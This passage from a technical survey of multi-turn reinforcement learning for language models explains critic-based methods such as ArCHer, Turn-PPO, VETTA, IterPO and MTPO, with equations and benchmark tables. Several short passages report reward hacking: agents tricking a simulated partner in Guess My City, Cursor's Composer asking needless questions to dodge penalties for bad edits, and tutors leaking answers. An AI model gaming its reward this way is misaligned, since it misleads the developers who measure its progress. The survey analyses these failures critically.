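Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the buffer. The first loss uses the one-step temporal-difference target from ILQL, with a whole reply as the action. For the second loss, the current policy generates a new reply to an old history from the buffer, and $\bar Q$ scores it. $V$ therefore estimates the value of the current policy even when the buffer's data is old, and the algorithm does not have to search for the best reply.

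The bars mark target networks, the slowly updated copies that ILQL also uses. ArCHer also trains two pairs of Q and V and uses the lower estimates, because the policy would otherwise learn to produce replies that a single critic overrates. The two pairs share most of one network, which saves memory but probably makes their errors more similar.

Third, the policy takes three REINFORCE steps, with the turn's advantage as the reward for every token in the reply:

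$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\Bigl[A(s,a) \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^i \mid s, a^{<i})\Bigr].$$

In the football example, every token of the question receives +0.15 and every token of a direct answer receives −0.15. RLHF has the same structure but uses a preference score instead of the advantage, so developers can reuse most RLHF code.

Giving every token in a reply equal credit makes updates noisy when replies are long. To reduce this noise, ArCHer can use an optional network that predicts the reply's advantage from the tokens written so far, and subtract this prediction from the actual advantage in the update. This addition greatly improved results on a city-guessing task, where replies are longer and more varied than in the other tests.

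### How much error a turn critic avoids

Zhou and colleagues also prove upper bounds on each critic's expected squared error in estimating advantages. Let $L$ be the maximum number of tokens in a reply. The token version uses a discount of $\gamma^{1/L}$ per token to make the two problems equivalent. The token critic's bound is then about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times the turn critic's. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the bound is 7.6 times as large, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 in the bound on root-mean-square error.

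The factor combines two opposing effects. A token critic gets $L$ times as many training examples from the same conversations, which divides its bound by $\sqrt{L}$. But its horizon is about $L$ times as long, which multiplies the bound by $L$.

The theorem assumes Bellman completeness and coverage. Bellman completeness means that applying a Bellman update to any function the critic can represent gives another function it can represent. Coverage means that the data includes every situation the policy gets into, and often enough. Completeness is no harder to satisfy for turns than for tokens, and coverage is equally demanding for both. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy either assumption exactly. The theorem also compares two worst-case bounds, so it doesn't show that a token critic will be less accurate on any particular task.

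### Tests on guessing games and shopping

Three of the five test tasks are from LMRL-Gym, the benchmark by Abdulhai and colleagues, or adapted from it. In these tasks, a small language model answers the agent's questions, so researchers can run many thousands of conversations with little compute.

| Task | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Detective Game | Investigates a murder in a text adventure, in up to 60 steps | Points for milestones, up to 360 |
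| Twenty Questions | Identifies one of 157 household items with yes/no questions | −1 per question until a correct guess, −20 at worst |
| Twenty Questions Subset | Does the same with only 10 items | As above |
| Guess My City | Identifies one of 100 cities with open questions | As above |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated shop and buys a requested item, in up to 10 steps | 0 to 1, by similarity to the request |

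The main experiments trained GPT-2 and compared ArCHer with token-level PPO, CHAI with five candidate replies per turn, and imitation of the best 10% of recent conversations. Every method started from the same model, trained on weak demonstrations. ArCHer matched the best alternative on Detective Game and did better than all of them on the other four tasks. On WebShop, it also beat GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt. Filtered imitation improved quickly and then stalled. CHAI also improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended lower, probably because it only reranks replies from a fixed model.

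The paper's headline figure, a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency, comes from Twenty Questions. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. PPO discards its conversations after each update, and on this task it improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new ones per update. But −17 is a low bar, since plain imitation of recorded games scored −16.8 in the paper's offline test. The ratio describes how quickly each method made its first small gains and says little about how much data either would need to play well. (The published settings also keep the policy fixed for the first 20 cycles on this task, or 2,560 conversations, so the count presumably leaves out this warm-up.)

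Training can also exploit weaknesses in the simulated partner. In Guess My City, agents learned to trick the partner into naming the city, so the researchers replaced any answer containing the name with a refusal. Even so, one successful dialogue printed in the paper ends with the agent repeating a garbled question about Taipei until the partner says yes. Some of the measured progress on this task may therefore reflect flaws in the partner.

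Other experiments tested individual parts of the design. Training became unstable with a buffer of only 48 conversations. When Monte Carlo returns replaced temporal-difference targets, the critic learned faster at first but then failed to improve reliably, because returns from old conversations reflect how earlier policies would have performed.

The researchers tested ArCHer with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral only on the ten-item version of Twenty Questions. Mistral learned much faster than GPT-2, but they didn't run the competing algorithms at that size, so the result doesn't show whether ArCHer would still outperform them with larger models.

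ArCHer can also learn from a fixed dataset. The offline test used Twenty Questions again:

| Critic and policy update | Average return |
|---|---|
| ILQL-style expectile, advantage-weighted imitation | −14.1 |
| Values of the recorded behaviour, advantage-weighted imitation | −14.5 |
| ILQL-style expectile, REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| Filtered imitation | −15.4 |
| Plain imitation | −16.8 |
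| ILQL-style expectile, REINFORCE alone | −20 |

The last variant uses the same policy update as the online version and got the worst possible score. REINFORCE moves the policy towards replies missing from the data, which brings back the overestimation ILQL was designed to avoid. Adding an imitation term prevents the collapse. The best variant beat filtered imitation by 1.3 questions per game, and its expectile accounts for at most 0.4 of that.

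### Generalised advantage estimation

After ArCHer, much of the field moved away from critics. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. This approximation gets cruder as interactions get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, GRPO penalizes the dozens of correct actions that follow as much as the mistake itself.

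Newer critics for such tasks mostly use generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO has long relied on. GAE blends one-step targets with Monte Carlo returns by adding up TD errors $\delta$ with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first TD error counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the observed return minus $V(s_t)$.

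In the football example, suppose the model asks which game the user means. The first TD error is $-0.1 + 0.9 - 0.65 = 0.15$. The second is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ if the final answer succeeds and $-0.9$ if it fails. The last column of the table shows what happens if the critic wrongly values the state after the user's response at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

| λ | Advantage of asking, answer succeeds | Answer fails | Average | Average with the critic's error |
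|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A low λ removes the noise, but if the critic is wrong, training discourages a useful question. A λ of 1 gives the right estimate on average despite the critic's error, but the estimate from a single conversation can be far off.

As with the discount, the best λ depends on whether the actions are turns or tokens. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried a λ of 0.999888 on single-turn reasoning tasks, which leaves the final reward with about 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens. Rewards were significantly higher than with a λ of exactly 1. Earlier comparisons often tested much smaller values, which almost erase the final reward in long replies, so they may have made critics look worse than they are.

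### One value per reply, or one per token as well

In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply GAE to whole replies. They argue that token critics struggle because the state sometimes grows by one token and sometimes by a whole block of text from the user or tool, and that a critic handling both learns an imprecise average.

Their critic outputs one value per turn, at the last token before the reply, and learns to predict the discounted return from that turn onwards. Unlike ArCHer, the method has no replay buffer and no Q-function. It takes the same computing time as token-level PPO, since only the loss changes. The method applies PPO's limit on policy changes to the probability of the whole reply, which makes the limit much stricter. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the reply becomes 22% more likely, which exceeds the usual limit of 20%.

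Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, add token credit back. One network with two output layers estimates a value for each turn and a value for each token, and GAE runs separately on both. The advantage of token $j$ in reply $k$ is

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\Bigl(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \text{average of } A_k^{\text{token}} \text{ over the reply}\Bigr).$$

Because the average is subtracted, the turn value determines the reply's overall credit, and the token values only redistribute credit within the reply. In one household task, the agent's final action had a turn advantage of 1.875, and the word "desklamp" received an additional 0.421. On WebShop, an agent using a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in 72.8% of tasks with the subtraction and 55.0% without it.

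Chen and colleagues also ran their own tests of the competing methods on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on ScienceWorld. The table gives success rates in per cent. GiGPO is a critic-free method that also compares actions taken in identical states.

| Method | Sokoban, final reward only | Sokoban, with step rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
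| PPO with token critic | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

The gap between the token critic and Turn-PPO is large in all three columns, which supports using turn values. The evidence for adding token values is weaker, since VETTA leads Turn-PPO by only 1.5 points on ScienceWorld and, with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, by 1.2 points (95.5% to 94.3%). The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

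VETTA also needs tuning for each task. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased success on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but lowered it on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%. With the settings used, the final reward also cancels out of the token term, leaving the average estimated value over the reply minus the estimate just before the token. A token therefore gets extra credit when the estimate just before it is below that average, whether or not the token improved anything.

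### Giving the critic the answer

Often only the user knows the information that determines whether a conversation succeeds, so the critic lacks it regardless of the size of the actions it evaluates. During training, however, developers may have a reference solution that they can show to the critic and hide from the policy. The policy then doesn't need the solution when people use the model.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *SWEET-RL* on ColBench, a benchmark they built around two collaborative tasks. In one, the model gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about missing details and write the code, which must pass ten hidden tests. In the other, it designs a web page to match one that only the simulated user can see. A critic that has the reference code can identify a question about empty lists as relevant before the finished function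 is tested.

SWEET-RL also avoids a separate value output. It defines the advantage of a reply as the average log-probability that the critic, itself a language model, gives to the reply's tokens. Training compares a better conversation $\tau^+$ with a worse one $\tau^-$ on the same task and raises the total advantage of the better one:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} A(s_t, a_t, c) - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} A(s_t, a_t, c)\Bigr).$$

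Here $c$ is the hidden reference solution and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The learned advantages are then used to rank replies at each turn, and the policy learns to prefer the higher-ranked ones. The method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn algorithms. With it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched or beat GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year.

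The argument against value outputs resembles the one behind Q-SFT, with the emphasis on how poorly a new layer generalises from limited data. Turn-PPO and VETTA use such layers successfully, but they collect new interactions throughout training. SWEET-RL learned from fixed sets of 15,000 programming and 6,000 design conversations, where poor generalisation does more harm.

Venkatraman and colleagues keep the value output and give a token-level critic either the correct answer or the policy's other attempts at the same task, with their rewards. This extra information must not depend on the token being evaluated. The rule allows a reference answer but excludes the test results of the current attempt, which could bias the policy's updates. If the rule is followed and λ is 1, a poor critic makes training noisier but doesn't change what the policy learns on average.

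### Whether critics repay their cost

The same paper contains some of the best evidence against ordinary critics, which get no extra information. Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models and compared critics with GRPO's baseline, the average reward of a group of attempts. An ordinary critic did better than the group average on a mixture of short reasoning tasks, slightly worse on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and clearly worse on Sudoku, where the model fills one cell per turn. A critic with extra information beat the group average on all three. It improved most on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to judge a half-filled grid.

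The Sudoku failure may come mostly from the start of training. The researchers also tested TETHER, a baseline that mixes the group average with the critic's estimate, weighting each by how well it predicts rewards. TETHER gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, even though the critic alone did worst there. The researchers suspect that the critic eventually became useful, but that its early errors had already held the policy back. The critic had only 20 updates before the policy started to learn. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its test, but fell short of the group average on Sudoku.

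A critic also needs extra hardware. The Sudoku runs with a critic used six servers with eight graphics processors each, while the runs without one used four such servers. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of attempts rather than total computing power, so a critic-free system with the same hardware could have made more attempts. They doubt that this would help much, since doubling a group from 8 to 16 attempts lowers the typical error of its average only from 0.19 to 0.13 on a task the model solves half the time.

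VETTA suggests that critics can use much less compute. Its critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld, this cut the critic's time per training step from 152 to 20 seconds, and the small critic led to higher success rates than the full one. If that holds for larger models, compute will be a weak argument against critics, and the main question will be how accurate they are. Zhang points out that a critic's estimates remain a proxy until someone checks them against what happens when the interaction continues from the same point.

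*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds its critic from such continuations. Its 4-billion-parameter model takes 3 to 6 seconds per move in the number puzzle 2048, which is too slow to play out many games from every position. A program that moves at random can finish over 1,000 games in less than 3 seconds, so *ProAct* uses the average score of random games as the value. One version of the method mixes this value with a trained turn critic's estimate.

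When training started from the original model, the mixture beat the trained critic alone on two variants of 2048 that the model had not practised, by 240 points to 203 and by 2,229 to 1,913. When the model already played well after learning from search results, the trained critic alone won, by 487 to 465 and by 6,249 to 5,818. This is probably because random play is a worse guide to a position's value for a strong player. The approach also worked less well when rewards were rare. In Sokoban, averaging 10 random games gave better results than averaging 1,000, because random moves hardly ever solve the puzzle and the few successes barely affected the larger average.

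The shortcut doesn't carry over to dialogue, because random text reveals nothing about how a conversation would go.

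## Using predicted conversation outcomes as the reward for single replies: IterPO

A company with a deployed chatbot keeps collecting finished conversations with real people. These show what happened after each reply the chatbot gave, but the company can't go back and try a different reply on the same customer. Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO) trains a Q-function on these conversations, then uses its predictions of the conversation's outcome as the reward in ordinary single-reply training. Like ArCHer, it combines value learning with a policy gradient, but it needs fewer networks.

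*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at Meta for an assistant that drafts a business's messages to its customers. The reward is 1 if the customer buys something or takes another step the business wants, and 0 otherwise. Staff can send a draft, edit it or ignore it, so a persuasive draft is worth little if they never send it. A Q-function trained on real outcomes takes this into account. The paper's first version used PPO and had no experiments. The current version uses GRPO and tests the method on negotiation games.

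### One round of training

IterPO is a batch-online method: the developer deploys a policy, collects a large batch of conversations, retrains the policy on them and deploys it again. The term comes from robotics, where Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, found that Q-functions improved robots much more than imitation did in this setting. A round has four steps:

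1. The current policy $\pi$ talks to users, and the system logs every conversation.
2. The system computes the return from each turn. If a conversation of three turns ends in a sale and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.
3. A network learns by ordinary regression to predict the return from the history and the reply. This gives an estimate of $Q^\pi$. In the experiments, the network was a frozen copy of the language model with a small trainable output layer.
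4. For each logged history, the policy writes eight new replies and the Q-function scores them. GRPO then makes the replies that scored above their group's average more likely.

Step 4 uses the Q-function's estimate in place of the rest of the conversation, so nobody responds to the new replies. This reduces the multi-turn problem to a series of single-turn problems, which developers can solve with existing RLHF software.

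The system fits a new Q-function in every round and needs no replay buffer, target network or separate V. It estimates the value of the current policy rather than the value of the best possible policy, which would require taking a maximum over all replies. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated improvement on the same data would soon push the policy towards replies unlike any in the log.

REFUEL (*Regressing the Relative Future*, 2024), an earlier method that simplifies ArCHer, doesn't use a Q-function. The system generates two replies to the same history, continues both conversations to the end, and fits the policy's relative preference between the replies to the difference in final reward. This needs a simulated user because a real person can't continue the same conversation twice.

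### Why better replies give better conversations

The method relies on the policy improvement theorem, a classical result in reinforcement learning. Suppose that a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[Q^\pi(s,a)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\bigl[Q^\pi(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Then $V^{\pi'}(s_0) \ge V^\pi(s_0)$ for every opening state $s_0$. In other words, if the new policy's replies have an expected Q at least as high as the old policy's in every state, its conversations go at least as well on average.

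This is not obvious, because $Q^\pi$ assumes that the old policy writes all the later replies. To see why it holds, let the new policy write only the first reply and the old policy write the rest. By the condition, the expected return is at least as high as before. Now let the new policy write the second reply too. The condition also holds in whatever state the conversation has reached, so the return can't fall. Repeating this for every turn replaces the old policy completely. Formally, the total gain is the sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's conversations:

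$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi'}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Bigr].$$

Policy iteration alternates between estimating $Q^\pi$ and improving the policy. The football example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the model asks half the time which game the user means, but then uses the user's answer only 20% of the time and otherwise guesses. Its success rate after asking is $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. After subtracting 0.1 for the delay, asking is worth 0.48, slightly less than guessing right away.

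| Policy | Asks first | Uses the response | Q(ask) | Q(answer) | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After round 1 | 30% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| After round 2 | 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The first round makes questions rarer, but it also teaches the model to use the responses it gets. The policy improves overall, and asking is worth 0.72 in the next batch, so the second round makes questions more common. The percentages after each round are illustrative, since the theorem gives only the direction of change. IterPO trains one reply at a time but still takes later turns into account, unlike training that replaces the measured outcome with an overseer's approval of each step.

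### Results on six negotiation games

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, as both negotiators, but trained only one of them. The trained agent sold used goods (Craigslist), split a sum of money (Ultimatum), divided books, hats and balls (Deal or No Deal), divided camping supplies (CaSiNo), recruited an employee (Job Interview) or settled the terms of a project (Alliance). It received a reward for a good deal and 0 for no deal, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn.

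In each of the four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations, four for each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the average discounted reward on 100 test scenarios per game, over three training runs. For each method, the researchers tested the version that had scored best during training.

| Game | Untrained | Imitating agreements | KTO | ArCHer (offline) | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
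| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

KTO raises the probability of replies from conversations that ended in agreement and lowers the probability of all other replies. Single-turn GRPO is IterPO with $\gamma = 0$, so it rewards only replies that immediately lead to a deal.

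IterPO has the highest average in five of the six games, but some of its gain does not depend on looking ahead. On Craigslist, single-turn GRPO, which does not look ahead, gains 0.18, compared with 0.19 for IterPO. Looking ahead helps more on Deal or No Deal, Job Interview and Alliance, although the difference on Job Interview is small compared with the variation between runs.

KTO and ArCHer both clearly beat IterPO on CaSiNo. A possible reason is that KTO trains directly on agreement, and the untrained model reached agreement in only 66% of these conversations, the lowest rate of the six. IterPO had raised that rate only to about 76% by the last round.

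The baselines are also weaker versions of the methods they are named after. ArCHer appears in its offline form, which imitates recorded replies, weighting some more than others, instead of using REINFORCE. Its best scores on Ultimatum are odd, at 0.67 in training and 0.91 in the test, because Ultimatum has only 15 possible scenarios and both sets repeat the same ones. A PPO baseline never beat the untrained model by more than 0.04, but it made only one pass over each logged batch, without the fresh conversations that PPO normally relies on. The results support IterPO for developers who can collect data only in batches, but they don't show that it would beat online methods given a good simulator.

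With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B as the learner, IterPO scored well above the alternatives on Job Interview and Alliance, about the same as the best alternative on three games, and far below KTO on CaSiNo (0.06 versus 0.23). The untrained Llama scored only 0.02 on CaSiNo. Jiang and colleagues note that the method needs a starting model that reaches enough agreements to learn from.

The trained agents closed deals faster and on better terms. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the untrained agent and its partner recalculated scores until the conversation ended without a deal after 11 messages. After training, the agent asked what the partner wanted and proposed a split that gave each side 8 points out of 10, which the partner accepted in the fourth message. As a recruiter, the trained agent revealed its private priorities in 11% of conversations, down from 25% before training. Its rate of conceding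 on the point the candidate was contesting rose from 52% to 80%.

### Errors in the Q-function

The theorem assumes exact Q-values. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version for estimates that are wrong by at most $\epsilon_Q$. If $\Delta$ is the new policy's gain in expected return from an opening state, then

$$(1-\gamma)\,\Delta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - (2\epsilon_Q + \delta_s)\Bigr].$$

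Here $\delta_s$ measures how far the optimiser falls short of the best policy for the estimated Q, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The error counts twice because the estimate may be too high for the new replies and too low for the old ones. With a KL penalty, the bound can be positive, since the policy changes only where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

The experiments used no KL penalty, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon_Q = 0.05$ and a perfect optimiser, it allows a loss of 1.0, which is more than any untrained score in the table. This is a worst case, but $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error over all possible histories and replies, including those the log barely covers.

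GRPO tends to exploit such errors because it reinforces whatever replies the Q-function rates highly. Suppose that in two football conversations the model answered for both games at once, and both users happened to be satisfied. The regression may value this kind of reply near 1 even if it usually satisfies only 60% of users. GRPO then makes it common, and the next batch contains enough examples to correct the estimate, but in a real deployment customers would receive the worse replies until then. An estimate that is too low is harder to correct. If the first round had reduced questions to 1% of openings, the next 400 conversations would contain about four, too few to show that asking had become worthwhile.

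In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how well refitting corrects such errors in single-turn preference training. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Over four rounds, the learned reward model's scores came closer to the rater's, but the gains shrank after the third round. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, as did restarting from the original policy each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited the reward model.

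IterPO fits Q only to the latest batch and improves the latest policy, so it has neither safeguard. Pooling batches would also be harder to justify for returns than for preferences between replies, which stay valid whichever policy wrote the replies. Returns from older policies can mislead a critic, as in ArCHer's test of Monte Carlo returns.

The Alliance results may show this problem. IterPO's test score there fell from 0.65 at its best round to 0.51 after the fourth, below KTO, ArCHer and single-turn GRPO. Jiang and colleagues note that over 95% of Alliance conversations ended in agreement after the first round, which left less to gain, but that explains a plateau better than a drop of this size. They recommend keeping the best version so far, which limits the loss in score but doesn't remove its cause. Alliance is also an odd test of negotiation, because both parties score highest on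 the same deal, although their instructions describe their preferences as probably opposed.

Another limit is noise in the returns, which is worst for the early turns of long conversations. The games ended within about ten turns, and most averaged three to five by the last round. The problem is harder in sales. If 2% of conversations end in a purchase and a better kind of reply raises this to 2.2%, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 40,000 conversations with each kind of reply. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by deriving a reward for each turn from the final outcome.

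### Partners played by models and real users

IterPO doesn't query a simulator while it updates the policy, but in these experiments a simulator produced all the logs. The partner was always the same fixed model, and an agent that learns to close deals quickly with it may do worse against people who bargain harder. The earlier *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested its dialogue models with 80 new human partners and used a KL penalty to limit overestimates for unrecorded replies.

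The software company Cursor uses a similar deployment loop for its coding model, Composer, though not IterPO. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens of user interactions, turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. They call the training signal noisy even with that much data. In comparisons between versions tested on real users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

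Composer also learned to ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead. For example, if a good edit earns 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being right is worth −0.2, so asking earns more on average. The rate of edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. A Q-function trained on whether the user's task was eventually finished would give endless questions a low value, if the log recorded this outcome correctly.

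### A tutor that chooses among four moves

*Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor* (Nam, Gottesman et al., 2025) avoids searching over possible replies by giving the policy only four actions: instruct, encourage, refocus the student or ask a question. A language model reduces the conversation to 25 features, such as whether the student is off topic. The policy uses these features to choose an action, and the language model writes the message. Finding the highest Q-value among four actions is trivial, and training doesn't need a GPU.

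The reward is +1 if the student gives the right answer within 20 turns and −1 otherwise. The researchers trained the policy with conservative Q-learning on 3,000 dialogues about one mathematics problem, with Claude 3 Sonnet writing both parts. They then used a Q-function to find 500 situations where a different action looked better, and generated five continuations from each. The policy trained on all 5,500 dialogues had the highest success rate with a simulated student, ahead of a prompted tutor and a policy trained by imitation.

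The share of successful dialogues in the data rose from 74.6% to 82.8%, which Nam and colleagues take as a sign that the Q-function had found better actions. But they prompted the model to keep writing each new dialogue until the student solved the problem, which could raise the share by itself.

The comparison with the prompted tutor has a similar weakness. That tutor was told not to give away the solution, but the prompt for the trained policy's messages had no such rule. A student who repeats a leaked answer counts as a success, so some of the trained policy's advantage may come from leaks. On seven new problems, the trained policy showed no clear gain over prompting.

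Other tutoring projects define the outcome differently. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) looks one turn ahead and rewards good teaching practice and messages likely to produce a correct response from the student. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) rewards whole conversations but trains online with a simulated student. According to the review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), rewarding immediate solutions makes tutors leak more answers, while stricter teaching rules reduce the number of problems students finish in the short term. Using a Q-function to carry a reward back from the end of a conversation doesn't correct a reward that counts a copied answer as learning.

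## Learning from comparisons of whole conversations: MTPO

Many conversations have no outcome, such as a sale or a correct answer, that a program could turn into a reward. Most people could say which of two lessons was better, for example, though few could score lessons on a consistent scale. Shani and colleagues (2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* to train models on such comparisons. A judge reads two complete conversations that started from the same prompt and picks the better one.

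A judge who compares single replies must guess how each conversation will continue, which is why raters may prefer a guess about football to a clarifying question. Shani and colleagues also give the example of a seller whose opening price looks far too high but is part of a plan that raises the final price. Playing both conversations to the end before judging them helps, but it still compares only replies to the same history, so a win means only that one reply was better than the other in a situation that may already have been bad.

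### When no reward fits the preferences

RLHF usually turns comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each conversation a score $r$ and sets the probability that the judge prefers $x$ to $x'$ to $\sigma(r(x) - r(x'))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A single score forces preferences to be transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that transitivity may hold for one person and still fail for a population.

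Suppose that a teacher can hold a discussion, give a lecture or run an experiment. Of the raters, 40% rank them in that order, 40% prefer experiment to discussion to lecture, and 20% prefer lecture to experiment to discussion. Every rater is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle:

| Style | Wins against discussion | Wins against lecture | Wins against experiment | Share at equilibrium |
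|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Lecture | 20% | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Experiment | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives discussion the highest score and predicts that it beats experiment 57% of the time, when it actually loses 60% of the time. A policy that maximised this reward would always hold a discussion, and would lose to a policy that always ran experiments.

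MTPO keeps the preference probabilities as they are. Let $\mathcal{P}(x \succ x')$ be the probability that the judge prefers conversation $x$, with $\mathcal{P}(x' \succ x) = 1 - \mathcal{P}(x \succ x')$, and let $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the average over conversations from two policies. The target is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, meaning that neither player can win more often by changing only its own policy. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium policy mixes the styles in the proportions in the last column and wins exactly 50% of the time against each style.

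If the raters were the students themselves, a teacher who first asked each student which style they liked would beat one who chose a style at random. Comparisons of whole lessons can reward asking this question, since the judge sees how the teacher used the answer.

### A Q-function for comparisons

MTPO adds a KL penalty with weight $\alpha$ that ties both players to a reference policy $\mu$. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. The value of reply $y_h$ after history $x_h$ is

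$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\mathcal{P}(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{k=h}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)[x_k] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Bigr],$$

where $x_{H+1}$ is the finished conversation. This Q-function depends on two policies, because a conversation is good or bad only in comparison with others. The opponent $\pi'$ also starts from the opening prompt, even when $x_h$ is in the middle of a conversation.

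Suppose a teacher has already lectured a frustrated student for five turns. With the best next reply, the conversation might win 20% of comparisons with fresh conversations, and with a poor reply, 5%. A judge who saw only the two replies would prefer the first. MTPO assigns both replies low values, which lower the value of the earlier decision to lecture.

At each iteration $t$, the opponent is the current policy itself, an arrangement known as self-play. The update is a form of mirror descent, which improves the policy while limiting how far it moves:

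$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\; e^{\eta_t Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(x,y)}.$$

The exponential gives more weight to replies that lead to wins, and the other two factors keep the new policy near the reference and the previous policy. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size.

With a fixed reward, the training target stays the same, but here it changes as the policy changes. Against an equal mixture of the three teaching styles, discussion wins 57% of comparisons, so the first update makes it more common. Once the policy uses discussion 80% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two styles, experiment wins 57% and discussion only 52%, so training shifts towards experiment. Without the pull towards a reference policy, the policy can circle the equilibrium indefinitely, and only the average of all its versions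 converges.

Shani and colleagues prove that with the pull, the latest policy converges. For $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$,

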